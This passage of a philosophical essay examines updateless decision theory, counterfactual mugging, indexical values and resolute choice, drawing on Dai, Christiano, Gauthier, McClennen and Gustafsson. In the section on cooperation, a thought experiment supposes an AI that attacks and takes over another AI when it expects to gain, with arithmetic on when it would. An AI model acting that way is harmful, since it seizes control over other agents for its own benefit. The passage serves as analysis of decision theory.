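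Neither point carries over to the single city. There, Paul learns at 8 that the Paul who hears nothing does not exist. One can describe everything he does with a fixed utility function, on which a stubbed toe is equally bad in either world, and a probability that falls to zero for one of the worlds. So someone may accept that a copy's concern narrows but deny that anything similar happens to a person who sees a coin land. To extend the argument from the copies to the coin, Christiano needs his earlier premise that an unrealised self is much like a similar person living elsewhere. He offers this premise as a report of how he feels, and a reader who thinks an unrealised self is nobody has no reason to accept it.

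Dai gives a different reason to think that values are involved. If an agent cares only about the real world, and is sure that there is only one, then its later self knows more about which world that is. It seems puzzling that the earlier self would want to overrule the later one. This makes more sense if the agent's values narrow as it learns, because the two selves then want different things. But Dai finds it odd that an altruist's values would narrow in this way.

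The critic he was answering replied that evidence alone can give two selves opposing incentives. The critic's example was Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will later pay him from a cash machine in town. In the desert, the traveller benefits if the driver predicts payment, but once at the cash machine, he would be better off keeping his money. The critic thought it confusing to call this a difference in values.

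Economists face the same problem when people revise their plans. In a well-known experiment, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20 per cent did so when they had a surprise chance to choose again. Many economists take such reversals as evidence of inconsistent preferences. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how weak this evidence is. Suppose that 80 per cent of the time a person will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and 20 per cent of the time she will feel gorged and prefer the healthy one by 5. In advance, the healthy snack is better by

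0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

She therefore plans to eat it and usually changes her mind, without being inconsistent. They prove, roughly, that for a common type of preference, a reversal is incompatible with maximising a constant expected utility only if it occurs with probability one.

Their model has no predictors, but one can apply it to counterfactual mugging. An updating agent would favour paying beforehand because of the prize on heads, and would reverse that ranking only on tails. By this standard, its behaviour is no evidence that its preferences changed. The same is true in the bell example, because the preferences Paul would have in the two possible worlds average out to his indifference at 7 AM.

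Transparent Newcomb looks worse for the updating agent. Before she looks, the player prefers to leave the small box, but she will prefer to take it whatever she sees, so her preference is certain to reverse. But the test doesn't settle her case, because the model assumes that the chance of each situation does not depend on the option chosen, and here the player's policy affects what she sees.

In the case of copies, whether preferences change depends on whether becoming a particular copy is a chance event, which Christiano's last imagined opponent disputes. In the comments on his *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the resulting copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other. Beforehand, the egoist wants the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units, but the chooser will keep the 1 unit.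 If the egoist has a one-half chance of becoming the chooser, giving is worth ½ × 2 to him and keeping is worth ½ × 1, so his preferences can be constant. If there is no fact about which copy he becomes, that explanation is unavailable and the reversal is certain.

### Freezing values or rewinding them

Dai wrote that post at least ten years before Christiano's, in order to ask how selfishness is possible at all. People seem to care more about themselves than about others, yet nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent:

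- Its utility depends on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
- It has a fixed utility function over what happens in the world, which has included a detailed description of the agent since its creation.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one.

The last design is the process Christiano later found in himself. When such an agent sees tails, its counterpart on heads becomes someone who has not made the same observation, so it refuses to pay Omega. The agent that values its perceptions refuses too. Dai concludes that neither agent is reflectively consistent, whereas the one with a fixed utility function is. He thinks people may be one of the two unstable kinds, or may once have been and have since made themselves stable. Elsewhere, he has argued that updateless theory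 requires a utility function fixed for all time.

One commenter doubted that a selfish agent needs a description of itself, since it could point to itself instead. A computer can store a pointer, a number that marks a position in one of its files, and the same number on another computer would pick out different data. This comparison also helps explain Christiano's phrase "the real me". Copying a person would copy the pointer, but each copy's pointer would pick out a different person.

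Dai then asks what an agent should do once it notices that its values have been narrowing. An AI of the third design would judge by its current values and freeze them by turning itself into an agent with a fixed utility function. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and try to restore his earlier values. If he restored the values he had before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish. Dai also considers keeping the inconsistent decision theory, on the grounds that one may value deciding in a way that is not too alien. He does not choose between these options.

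The question is awkward for Christiano's view. An agent about to meet Omega has already made many observations, and on his account each may have made it lose some concern. If losing concern is a defect, the agent seems to have as much reason to undo the old losses as to prevent the next one. But if the old losses are acceptable because the agent endorses its current values, the player who has just seen the empty box can defend her new values in the same way.

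### What an agent gains by keeping its concern

Dai raised the practical question underlying Christiano's post. If Paul could alter his brain before the copying so that each copy would still care about both, would he do it, and should he?

Christiano answered that he would want to resolve to keep caring about his copies after learning which one he was, but would not particularly want to undo earlier changes to his values. He thought standard decision-theoretic and moral arguments would make the copies quite altruistic towards one another anyway. Partly for that reason, he was unsure whether an agent should modify itself to avoid preference changes in general, unless doing so took very few resources.

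He was more confident about one kind of change, in which an agent's preferences are about to turn at random into either A or B. The agent should be willing to give something up to have them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of A and B instead. Whichever way the random event turned out, its later self would then accept a small loss for one set of values in return for a large gain for the other. In the case of copies, A is concern for one Paul, B is concern for the other, and the original Paul already has the mixture, so he gets its benefit by keeping his present values.

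Another commenter thought that such mutually beneficial trades were only a small part of the gain. Copies that can benefit from a trade are probably similar enough to make it while staying selfish, if they reason evidentially, with each treating its own choice as a sign of the other's. Extending Dai's example of 1 unit for oneself or 2 for the other copy shows the rest of the gain.

| Who gets the choice | If choosers keep the 1 unit | If choosers give the 2 units |
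|---|---|---|
| Both copies | each gets 1 | each gets 2 |
| One copy only | chooser gets 1, the other gets 0 | chooser gets 0, the other gets 2 |

When both copies choose, both do better by giving. When only one chooses, giving raises the total but leaves the chooser with nothing, so it is a one-way transfer based on how the earlier self weighed the copies. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, since the tails self pays and the heads self collects. The commenter added that keeping one's values also affects which future selves come to exist, which those selves may not care about, but still thought the overall result was good.

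This point matters for Christiano's answer to a further objection. If the creature on Tuesday is a different agent, then the creature on Monday would be setting someone else's values to match its own, which another reader compared to brainwashing. Christiano accepts that a creature should respect its successors' values much as it respects other agents' values. He makes an exception for transparent Newcomb because, he argues, the agent's present values are already a reasonable compromise among its possible future selves, and keeping them carries out trades that benefit all of those selves. But if most of the benefit comes from transfers, some of them predictably lose. The original Paul still has a reason to impose the compromise, because he values both copies, but the losing copy gets nothing in return.

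### Learning to be a better agent

Another reader objected that many updates involve no change in preferences. People learn to make better decisions and act more effectively, and this seems to make them more fully the agents they already were.

Christiano's view can accommodate much of this. An updateless agent still acts on what it observes, so when it learns where the food is, it goes there, without having to care less about the worlds where the food is somewhere else. An updating agent would go to the same place, and any concern it lost for those other worlds wouldn't affect its behaviour.

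The objection is stronger when the agent learns that its prior was wrong. Suppose that, because of an arithmetic slip, an agent's prior gives Omega's coin a 90 per cent chance of heads when it should be 50 per cent. After tails, the uncorrected prior gives the heads world a caring weight of 9, and the agent will pay $100 for a counterfactual prize of only $12. If it corrects the slip, it will pay only for a prize of more than $100. It would be strange to say that correcting the slip made the agent care less about the heads world. Soto warns that agents that fix their priors early may act very foolishly for this kind of reason. He adds that updateless choice isn't always well defined when an agent has an insight it had never considered when it set its prior.

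It is harder to tell a correction from a loss of concern when the uncertainty is mathematical. Soto describes a mugging that depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. Before calculating the digit, an agent gives weight to both possibilities and would want to commit to paying. Calculating it is an ordinary improvement in the agent's knowledge and may help in many other situations, but an agent that updates on the result stops giving any weight to the other case. Soto thinks agents face this trade-off for every piece of information they might learn. Agents can also update on some things and not others, to varying degrees, and he doubts that any simple rule could determine which things they should update on.

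## The view that values stay fixed and only the object of choice changes

Christiano explains the difference between updating and updateless agents by what they care about. The opposing view is that they differ only in what they evaluate. A decision theory takes a utility function as given and ranks options by it, so two agents can want the same things and still choose differently because one evaluates acts and the other evaluates policies.

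### One utility function, two ways to use it

The same utility function U appears in the sums that define the two agents. The updateless agent's sum contains no caring weight. That weight appeared only when we rewrote a choice between policies as a choice between acts. Someone who thinks the agent's values stay fixed can therefore accept the algebra but deny that it describes anything the agent wants.

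An agent that judges policies by its prior can still use what it has since learned, though critics sometimes suppose otherwise. The philosopher William MacAskill raised this objection with Abram Demski, using the example of a woman choosing a sandwich. She expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but she has now tasted both and knows that she prefers hummus. Her prior seems to favour avocado. Demski answered that her policy can depend on which one she turns out to prefer. Suppose she was at first 60 per cent confident of preferring avocado, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always eating avocado then has an expected value of 0.6 under her prior, while eating whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected value of 1.

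Dai had given a similar example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an AI states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The AI never updates. Its answer to "two red balls so far" affects its score only in runs where the first two balls are red, and in those runs three of the remaining eight balls are red. Under the best policy, the AI therefore answers 3/8, as an updating agent would. It would be odd to explain this answer by saying that the AI cares about urns that don't exist.

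When a predictor is involved, the two agents act differently, and Demski compares this to the difference between optimal and subgame-optimal strategies in game theory. An optimal strategy has the highest expected payoff from the start of the game. A subgame-optimal strategy must also be best from each later point onwards. Updateless choice corresponds to the first standard and causal decision theory to the second. Both standards use the same payoffs, and a game theorist who switches from one to the other doesn't suppose the player's tastes have changed.

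Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed at MIRI, considers all instances of an agent's algorithm because the agent's choice takes effect through each of them. The utility function alone determines whose benefit counts. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* defines the link between instances without mentioning concern for them. A common summary of the theory, given in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), is that it chooses the output with "the best effects across all instances of that algorithm", which could sound like an instruction to benefit every instance.

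### The exchange with Heighn

In September 2023, the blogger omnizoid argued in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that functional decision theory describes what kind of agent it is beneficial to be, not what it is rational to do. Suppose someone is very likely to create people who will, once they exist, cut off their own legs for no benefit. Being that kind of person makes you more likely to exist, but once you exist, you gain nothing by cutting off your legs. At that point, omnizoid wrote, you don't care about other agents of your type. Heighn argued in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that the two questions are the same, because doing something in a given problem is wise if and only if you want to be an agent who does it.

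The remark about not caring drew two comments. One reader pointed out that such an agent could not credibly accept a bet on a fair coin that pays $20 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $9.50, but on tails the agent would no longer care about its winning variant, so it would refuse to pay.

Another reader concluded that the two camps differ in their preferences. On this view, the functional theorist values all copies of itself equally, while the causal theorist has indexical values and cares only about the copy it finds itself to be. The argument over which camp is more rational would then be mostly semantic. The reader put the names of both theories in quotation marks because either theory could go with either set of values, and claimed only that the difference in values reproduces the verdicts people usually associate with each camp.

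Heighn disagreed entirely, writing that a decision theory doesn't value anything and that the values have to come from a utility function. Heighn's example was the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two psychological duplicates each care only about shortening their own sentence. Functional decision theory still recommends cooperating, because each twin recognises that the other will make the same choice, and each serves less time if both cooperate than if both defect.

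In the version with money, described earlier, such an agent likewise cooperates without counting any of the twin's money in her own payoffs. A causal reasoner defects for an extra $1,000, but she would cooperate too if she cared a little about the twin. Cooperating causes the twin to receive an extra $1,000,000, so she only needs to value the twin's money at more than a thousandth of her own.

An agent can therefore cooperate with its twin because of selfish reasoning about the twin or slight concern for it. If a coin toss decided the twin's move, the selfish agent would defect, but the concerned agent would still cooperate.

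The reader replied that the twin dilemma was a stronger case for functional decision theory, but that the claim was about a different kind of case, where one copy makes itself worse off so that others gain. Examples are transparent Newcomb and the Bomb case, in which a predictor's very rare mistake leaves the agent facing a lethal option. Each twin gets something back for cooperating, but in counterfactual mugging the self that sees tails gets nothing.

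Heighn's example shows that an agent can benefit its copies without valuing them. But the twins observe nothing before they choose, so the example tests logical dependence, not what refusing to update does to an agent's values. An updating agent that takes logical dependence into account also cooperates. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that functional decision theory, in its main published formulation, does update. An agent following it would therefore switch to updateless decision theory if it knew it was about to enter certain games where the players' positions differ. This may not apply to the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

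The reader has shown that our intuitions about one-sided cases may be intuitions about whom to care about. Heighn's side can answer that, before the toss, a person who cares only about his own money has an even chance of seeing heads or tails, and paying is the policy with the best prospects for him. On this account, he pays on tails because of the same selfish utility function and the same prior. A critic can ask whether that utility function is still selfish when the person paying knows that he is the one who loses. The twin dilemma doesn't help answer this, because neither twin knows that he is the one who loses.

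### Values without a "me"

Dai joined the exchange. He thought the reader had a fair point, and that it explained why many people find updateless theory counterintuitive. But he corrected one detail and denied that the debate was mostly semantic.

In updateless theory, the utility function assigns values to possible histories of the world. It doesn't apply to "centred" histories, which also specify which person is "me", so it can't express indexical preferences. It can still value some copies of the agent more than others, as long as the weights never change with what the agent observes.

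In the earlier case, one of two copies chooses between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 for the other. Suppose copy 1 always counts three times as much as copy 2.

| Who chooses | Fixed weights, 3 for copy 1 and 1 for copy 2 | Indexical values |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | keeps the 1 unit (worth 3, against 2 for giving) | keeps the 1 unit |
| Copy 2 | gives the 2 units (worth 6, against 1 for keeping) | keeps the 1 unit |

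If the original and both copies have the same fixed weights, they agree about what each copy should do. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* gave a related example of partiality without indexical values. An agent could care about a particular individual, including that individual's counterfactual instances, without being that individual.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai listed indexical values first among the open problems. These values are not reflectively consistent, and updateless theory "solves" this only by assuming that the agent has none, though people do seem to have them. One reader suggested giving priority to the original, so that a person unsure whether he was the original or a copy would follow the original's interests. That would be selfish in the everyday sense. Another reader doubted that there is always a well-defined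 original, and the first proposed that when there isn't one, priority should go to whichever successor the original would have chosen.

In the discussion of MacAskill's criticism that Demski also joined, Dai had shown what the restriction does. An indexically selfish person who may be inside the predictor's simulation refuses a costly act, as the selfish player does in Christiano's version with simulations, because the act can't help her if she is simulated and hurts her if she is real. An updateless agent can't reason this way, because the theory in effect makes it altruistic towards its copies.

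Some people are content with that. One reader, replying to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, wrote that they would want the version of themselves outside the simulation to be happy too, and that functional decision theory is not to blame for working badly with indexical selfishness.

Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit to the costly act before opening her eyes, so her refusal would only show that she had missed a useful commitment. Dai replied that the selfish person could accept this and still say that, since she made no commitment, refusing is rational given her values. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that her values were wrong.

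The commenter then suggested that she could become updateless from that moment on. Her new utility function would count only the copies that had made no commitment and had seen what she saw. This function would have the form the theory requires, and she would still refuse. Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but said she would no longer be indexically selfish. She would be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and might want to think about it for a long time before making the change.

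Whether becoming updateless changes an agent's goals depends on whether those goals are indexical, meaning defined in terms of "me". An agent whose values have always been about the world as a whole can become updateless without changing them, but a person with indexical values has to change hers, because she must first replace "me" with a description that will always pick out the same individuals.

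It also explains why Dai thinks the dispute is about more than words. An indexically selfish person who could edit her own mind would have an incentive to give up both causal decision theory and her indexical values, so "just use causal decision theory" is not a stable policy for her. If the two camps differed only in vocabulary, neither would have a reason to adopt the other's view.

Dai does not think that calling something a preference settles the question. He was discussing the related idea that rival ways of reasoning about one's place in the world are really different preferences. He regards the problem as unsolved until someone shows which of these preferences are right, or that there is no fact about which are right. He added that updateless theory turns such problems into ethical ones, which people do not have a great record of solving.

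Vanessa Kosoy, another decision theorist in the discussion, was less inclined to accommodate indexical values. She argued that committing in advance to care about one's copies always makes sense, so not doing so is irrational. She compared this failure to hyperbolic discounting, which also puts a person's different selves in conflict. Both may accurately describe human psychology, but she thought a rational agent should be able to resolve such conflicts by internal negotiation.

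### Instability without indexical values

One reader of Dai's 2023 post asked whether non-indexical values are also unstable in an agent that updates, and they are. Suppose a woman wants money only for a hospital, which exists whichever way Omega's coin lands, and doesn't care who provides it. Before the toss, she wants to be someone who pays on tails. After seeing tails, she is certain that paying would cost the hospital $100 and gain it nothing, so she refuses. Her utility function has the form Dai requires both before and after the toss.

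| Agent | One of two copies chooses | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Updating, indexical values | reverses its earlier preference | reverses |
| Updating, fixed values | keeps it | reverses |
| Updateless, fixed values | keeps it | keeps it |

In the copying case, an updating agent avoids a reversal if its values are not indexical, because it knew from the start that both copies would exist. To avoid one in the mugging, it also has to stop updating. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes the two problems. If an agent expects its future self to update, to have indexical values, or both, that self may act against the agent's present preferences. The agent might not want to bind its future self to a particular policy, because the future self will have more computing power. The commenter's solution is to become updateless and also give up indexical values.

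The hospital's supporter is the best example for the view that values stay fixed. Nothing in her utility function refers to herself, so learning who or where she is can't change what that function means. Christiano could still say that she has stopped caring about the hospital in the heads world, even though she would describe a good outcome the same way before and after the toss.

### Cooperation as caring or as correct reasoning

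Another discussion of Dai's 2023 post began with his puzzle about mixed populations, in which a few causal agents can outscore an updateless majority. A reader, cousin_it, suggested that the majority score lower because of whom they care about, not because of their decision theory. Suppose two groups enter a prisoner's dilemma tournament, and each adopts the strategy that maximises its own average score. The smaller group does better, but no member of the larger group would want to become selfish, because that would harm the group.

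cousin_it then saw another way to describe the case. Perhaps the agents cooperate because they are smart enough to use the right decision theory, and not because they care about one another. The difference between these explanations proved hard to formalise.

Dai doubted that group size could be the whole explanation, because a lone updateless agent among causal ones gets no such advantage. cousin_it answered that the situation is symmetrical if both groups can coordinate internally and each cares only about its own members.

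Dai replied with a test that separates caring from coordinating. Suppose an AI that cooperates by logical dependence gets a single chance to attack and take over another AI of the same kind, which has no say in the matter. If it cared about the other AI, it would hold back, but if it was only coordinating, Dai thought it would attack if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. He allowed that it might refrain because its decision was correlated with those of other AIs that could attack it. That would still not be caring, because the reasoning is very different.

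cousin_it thought that concern for other such agents ought to follow from the right decision theory, and described how it might. Imagine an agent that has just woken up. It has observed nothing about the world, and its own utility function is in a sealed envelope in front of it. It can open the envelope, or it can first commit itself to cooperating with everyone else who is ever in the same position. Wide cooperation probably increases total utility, and so the expected utility of each agent. The agent should therefore commit itself and only then look. If it later has a chance to kill another such agent in its sleep and steal five dollars, destroying more value than it gains, the commitment will stop it.

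Some arithmetic shows how far this answers Dai's test. Suppose that the attacker gains $5, the victim loses the equivalent of $20, and an agent that has not opened its envelope expects to be the attacker with probability s and the victim otherwise. If its choice settles what every agent in its position will do, a policy of attacking is worth

5s − 20(1 − s)

With an even chance of each role, this is −$7.50, so the agent commits to not attacking. An agent that gave the victim's losses equal weight would also refuse to attack, so the test no longer distinguishes the two. But if the agent has reason to think it will usually be the stronger party, and s is 0.9, attacking is worth $2.50. The agent then adopts a policy of attacking, while the one that gives the victim's losses equal weight still refuses.

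The envelope also changes the theory by making the agent updateless about its own goals. Dai's version starts from a known utility function, but cousin_it's agent has to average over everything it might turn out to want, so it needs a common scale for comparing, say, one agent's paperclips with another's paintings. This difficulty is easy to miss in the example because the payoffs are in dollars.

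Caspar Oesterheld reaches a similar policy without an envelope. He argues that if civilisations in distant parts of the universe reason alike, each can make it more likely that the others will take its values into account by taking theirs into account. To get the full benefit, they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. An agent that did so would act as if it cared about all the others, but it would know its own values from the start and expect the policy to serve them.

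Dai's test therefore still applies, but the envelope moves the decision to a time when the agent has no goals of its own to favour. An agent that has read its utility function without first making the commitment can still fail the test. An agent that made the commitment will pass, but it then pursues a mixture of many agents' goals instead of the goals in its envelope. This suits cousin_it, who wanted caring to follow from correct reasoning. It fits less well with the view that only the object of choice has changed, because an agent that no longer acts on its own utility function seems to have acquired a different one.

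### One decision instead of many

All this assumes that the agent has a utility function to keep. Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, has questioned whether an updateless agent needs one of the usual kind. People who maximise expected utility make separate decisions that fit together. Someone whose decisions don't fit together may pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with A again but less money. But an agent that settles its whole policy at the outset makes only one decision, which has no others to fit with. Its individual acts, such as handing Omega $100 for nothing, may conflict with the goals we attribute to it and make sense only as parts of the policy.

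A possible example is the agent mentioned earlier that wants its heads self and its tails self to be equally rich. It wants $100 on tails if its policy gives it $100 on heads, but not if its policy gives it nothing on heads. It can rank whole policies, but it has no fixed ranking of acts on tails.

Nesov's argument removes only one reason for having expected-utility preferences. The usual axioms concern what an agent would choose from each possible set of options, so someone who buys only one thing in her life can still have circular preferences. Nesov also finds it natural to expect some coherence between an agent's acts, and thinks this calls updatelessness into question.

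Tyrrell McAllister kept the standard utility function but gave a different account of what the agent cares about. In *UDT agents as deontologists*, he observes that it is easy to understand why someone would build an updateless agent. A builder who will receive whatever the agent earns, and who doesn't yet know how Omega's coin will land, does best with an agent that pays. It is much harder to imagine what the agent is thinking when it hands over the money. McAllister describes three possibilities:

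- It regards all possible worlds as equally real and acts in all of them at once.
- It believes that only one world is actual, but continues to care about the others, and is glad that Omega paid its heads self in a merely possible world.
- It cares only about the actual world, and there only about whether its act is right, meaning that the act maximises a fixed function that its builder gave it.

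McAllister develops the last of these. On this reading, the prior is just part of the calculation that defines a right act, and no longer expresses what the agent believes. The agent resembles a deontologist, who judges acts by rules rather than consequences. It loses $100 on tails but gets what it wants, which is to have acted rightly. If Omega asked it to give up utility instead of money, it could not comply, because acting rightly would always give it all the utility it could have.

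Readers objected that one could describe any agent this way. One reader imagined an agent that always takes the first option presented but is happy when it happens to win a million dollars, and argued that how an agent chooses need not be connected to how it evaluates the results. McAllister replied that he was offering a way to make sense of updateless agents, not a claim about what goes on inside them, and he changed "are" to "as" in the title. Even so, his reading offers little support to the view that values stay fixed. If someone wanted money before she became updateless and afterwards wants only to have done the right thing, her preferences have changed.

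## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan without a new preference

More than twenty years before Nesov described counterfactual mugging, philosophers were arguing about a similar question. Can someone carry out a plan that she would now rather drop, or must she first come to prefer it again? McClennen (1993) argues in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that she can carry it out without first regaining that preference. He introduced this idea as resolute choice in 1985 and developed it in a 1990 book. Most examples in this debate are about diets, harvests and coffee breaks, and few contain a predictor.

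### Three ways to plan a coffee break

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives an example. A woman on her coffee break can watch no television or watch one episode of a series. If she watches one, she can then go back to work or watch another. At the start of the break she most wants to watch one episode, and she would rather watch none than two, because she will not finish her work if she watches two. After the first episode she would rather watch another than stop, though she still prefers one episode to none. After the second, her original preferences return.

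A naive chooser makes the plan she likes best, ignoring how her preferences will change. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best result they allow. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek uses three of McClennen's conditions to show what each kind of chooser gives up.

| Chooser | What she does | Requirement she gives up |
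|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans to watch one episode, then watches two | a plan should remain acceptable while she carries it out |
| Sophisticated | watches nothing | she should aim for the same result whether she decides once or in several steps |
| Resolute | watches one episode and stops | separability |

Separability is the principle that what is rational for an agent to choose depends only on what it can still reach. McClennen tests for it by imagining that the agent faces the remaining choice with nothing before it. If the woman had the preferences she has after the first episode, and someone offered her a choice between an episode and her work, she would watch the episode. Separability therefore requires her to watch a second one now. An updateless agent violates separability when it pays Omega, because after tails it can no longer reach the $10,000.

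### The case against separability

The sophisticated chooser watches no episodes, even though she prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break. She could pay a colleague to switch off the television after one episode, but that would leave her poorer at every stage than if she had stopped on her own. McClennen points out that decision theorists already tell naive choosers to become sophisticated because they would do better. He thinks the same reasoning should lead sophisticated choosers to become resolute.

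McClennen considers two defences of separability. Some theorists regard it as a requirement of consistency, but he sees no reason why a choice in the middle of a plan must match the choice one would make afresh, and forty years of debate have shown that people's intuitions differ. Others argue that only an agent's present preferences can move it to act. McClennen replies that a person can have a reason, and not merely a taste, for taking past decisions into account, because her earlier and later selves gain by coordinating. He sets aside people who just happen to like keeping to plans, and writes that resolute people choose "as if they valued carrying through on plans".

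That description is ambiguous. Resoluteness could be an ability to make commitments to oneself, so that the woman still wants the second episode but stops anyway. It could also be a sensitivity of preference to context, so that someone halfway through a plan ranks her options differently from someone who meets them afresh. A person may have either trait without the other, since someone with great willpower may still rank her options afresh at every step, and someone whose ranking already reflects how she got there needs no willpower. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, reads McClennen in the second way. On his reading, adopting a plan influences how the agent later evaluates its options and can reverse its preference between two of them. A resolute agent of this kind does acquire a new preference by planning.

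McClennen's argument supports fewer sacrifices than updateless decision theory does. He recommends plans that leave some of an agent's selves better off than sophisticated choice would, and none worse off. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, never taking the small box meets this standard because the agent gets $10,000 instead of $1,000. Paying Omega doesn't meet it, because the self who pays after tails is $100 worse off.

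The two theories also address different kinds of agent. In *Connections*, a chapter of the 1990 book, McClennen says he has been concerned with agents who do not evaluate options as the standard expected utility approach requires. An updating agent that meets Omega can meet those requirements and still become dynamically inconsistent, because Omega makes what happens in one branch of the tree depend on its prediction of what the agent would do in another.

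Resolute choice also requires a plan the agent has already adopted, whereas Omega's agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it has no plan to keep. Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, quotes a note from McClennen's 1990 book that would close this gap. The note leaves open the possibility that an agent should consider what it would have resolved earlier, had it thought about the matter. An updateless agent asks much the same question and answers it using its prior.

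### Gauthier's farmers

David Gauthier, whom Soares and Fallenstein credit with an early argument for choosing policies, gave a different defence of acting on a plan. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts David Hume's story of two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return, but the first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, helping would take work and gain him nothing.

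Suppose the first farmer always does what will make his life go best from that moment on, and knows this about himself. He can't sincerely promise to help, and he is a poor liar, so he harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its effects on how well our lives go, including the effects of the acts it makes possible as well as those it leads us to choose. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to keep his assurances can give them sincerely, so he gets help. When he later returns the help, his act is rational because it results from the best way of deliberating, even though he knows that leaving for Florida would now be better for him.

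Gauthier imagines an objector who agrees that the farmer should train himself to return the help but calls this a useful form of irrationality. The objector judges each act by its success, much as one judges each belief by its truth. Gauthier sees no reason to think that individual acts have such a standard. He thinks it is a mistake to call a way of deliberating rational if it defeats the agent's own aim and another way does not.

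This seems to be what one needs to argue that an updateless agent's values stay fixed. The farmer keeps the same aim throughout and never comes to want to help for its own sake. But Gauthier thinks one should honour an assurance only if, when the time comes, one expects to do better by honouring it than if one had given no assurance at all. Someone who promises to meet a friend tomorrow "come what may", forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should therefore break the promise.

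Thoma points out that the same rule can apply to resolutions we make to ourselves. The table applies this rule to the earlier cases, using the predictor that errs one time in a hundred and fills the big box only for agents that would never take the small one. Without a resolution, the agent always takes the small box.

| When the time comes | Result of keeping the resolution | Expected result with no resolution | Verdict of Gauthier's rule |
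|---|---|---|---|
| The big box is full | $10,000 | $1,100 | leave the small box |
| The big box is empty | $0 | $1,100 | take the $1,000 |
| Omega's coin has landed tails | −$100 | $0 | keep the money |

Under Gauthier's rule, the agent therefore refuses Omega. In transparent Newcomb, it takes the small box only if the big one is empty. By the prior, that policy is worth far less than never taking the small box, and even $10 less than making no resolution. Gauthier admits that his account has limits of this general kind. He concludes that, because an agent deliberates from different standpoints as time passes, no link between its aim and its reasons can guarantee that acting on its reasons always gives it the best expected life.

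### Acting against a preference or revising it

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains the most thorough attack on resolute choice. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose an agent owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader first offers to go away for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the trader offers to swap B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent foresees that it would accept C at the last step, because it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept B at the step before, because it prefers B to C. So it pays the fee at the start, because it would rather have A and slightly less money than end up with B. A resolute agent could keep A for nothing by deciding to refuse every offer and then doing so.

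Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might manage this, and cites McClennen's writings as a source for three of them. In one of the six, which he calls the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan even though it prefers not to. He finds this view in Gauthier and in Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Buchak allows rational agents to care about the overall spread of a gamble's possible results. Such an agent may favour a plan as a whole but dislike a later step considered alone, so resoluteness can be useful to it even if its tastes never change.

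Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. A proper description of the final outcomes includes everything the agent cares about, so if the agent still prefers to deviate, nothing else it cares about could give it a reason to follow the plan. One might answer that following the plan is better than never having made it, which is the comparison Gauthier's rule uses. Gustafsson replies that when the agent has to act, it can only follow the plan or deviate, and it prefers to deviate.

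Many people would describe an updateless agent with ordinary values this way. It knows that the coin landed tails and would rather keep the $100, but it hands over the money. It can't even offer the justification that Gustafsson rejects, since on tails it would have been better off without the policy.

On the Revision Approach, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences so that it wants to carry out each step. The agent that owns A comes to prefer A to both B and C, so the trader's offers no longer tempt it. Gustafsson replies that if agents have to replace their preferences to escape a money pump, the original preferences still look irrational. He also thinks that revising one's preferences is an extra option that belongs in the decision tree as a separate choice, and one could then attach a cost to it that is high enough to make it unattractive.

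An updateless agent fits this approach if we take the caring weight literally and say that the agent has come to value the heads self's money. Gustafsson's objections are then weaker. The updating agent prefers more money to less, which is sensible, so its trouble with Omega does not show that it should have had a different preference. The point about costs does not apply to an agent that has always been updateless, because it has no change to pay for. It does apply to an updating agent that hears of the game before the toss. That agent would pay up to $4,950 to become one that pays on tails, and would stay as it is if the price were higher.

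Together, the objections to these two approaches give the strongest argument that updateless choice must involve a change of preferences. If the agent prefers to keep its $100 on tails, handing over the money looks irrational. If it doesn't, it no longer wants what an ordinary person in its position would want, so its preferences must have changed.

### Other ways to be resolute

Gustafsson's four remaining approaches can be read as attempts to avoid this dilemma. On the Constraint Approach, an agent that has adopted a plan becomes unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can plainly break their plans. He also treats such a constraint as an extra option missing from the original tree. The approach would suit a machine whose designer had worked out the best policy in advance and built it to follow that policy. But updateless decision theory is supposed to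 guide a choice, and the agent compares paying with refusing as two things it could do.

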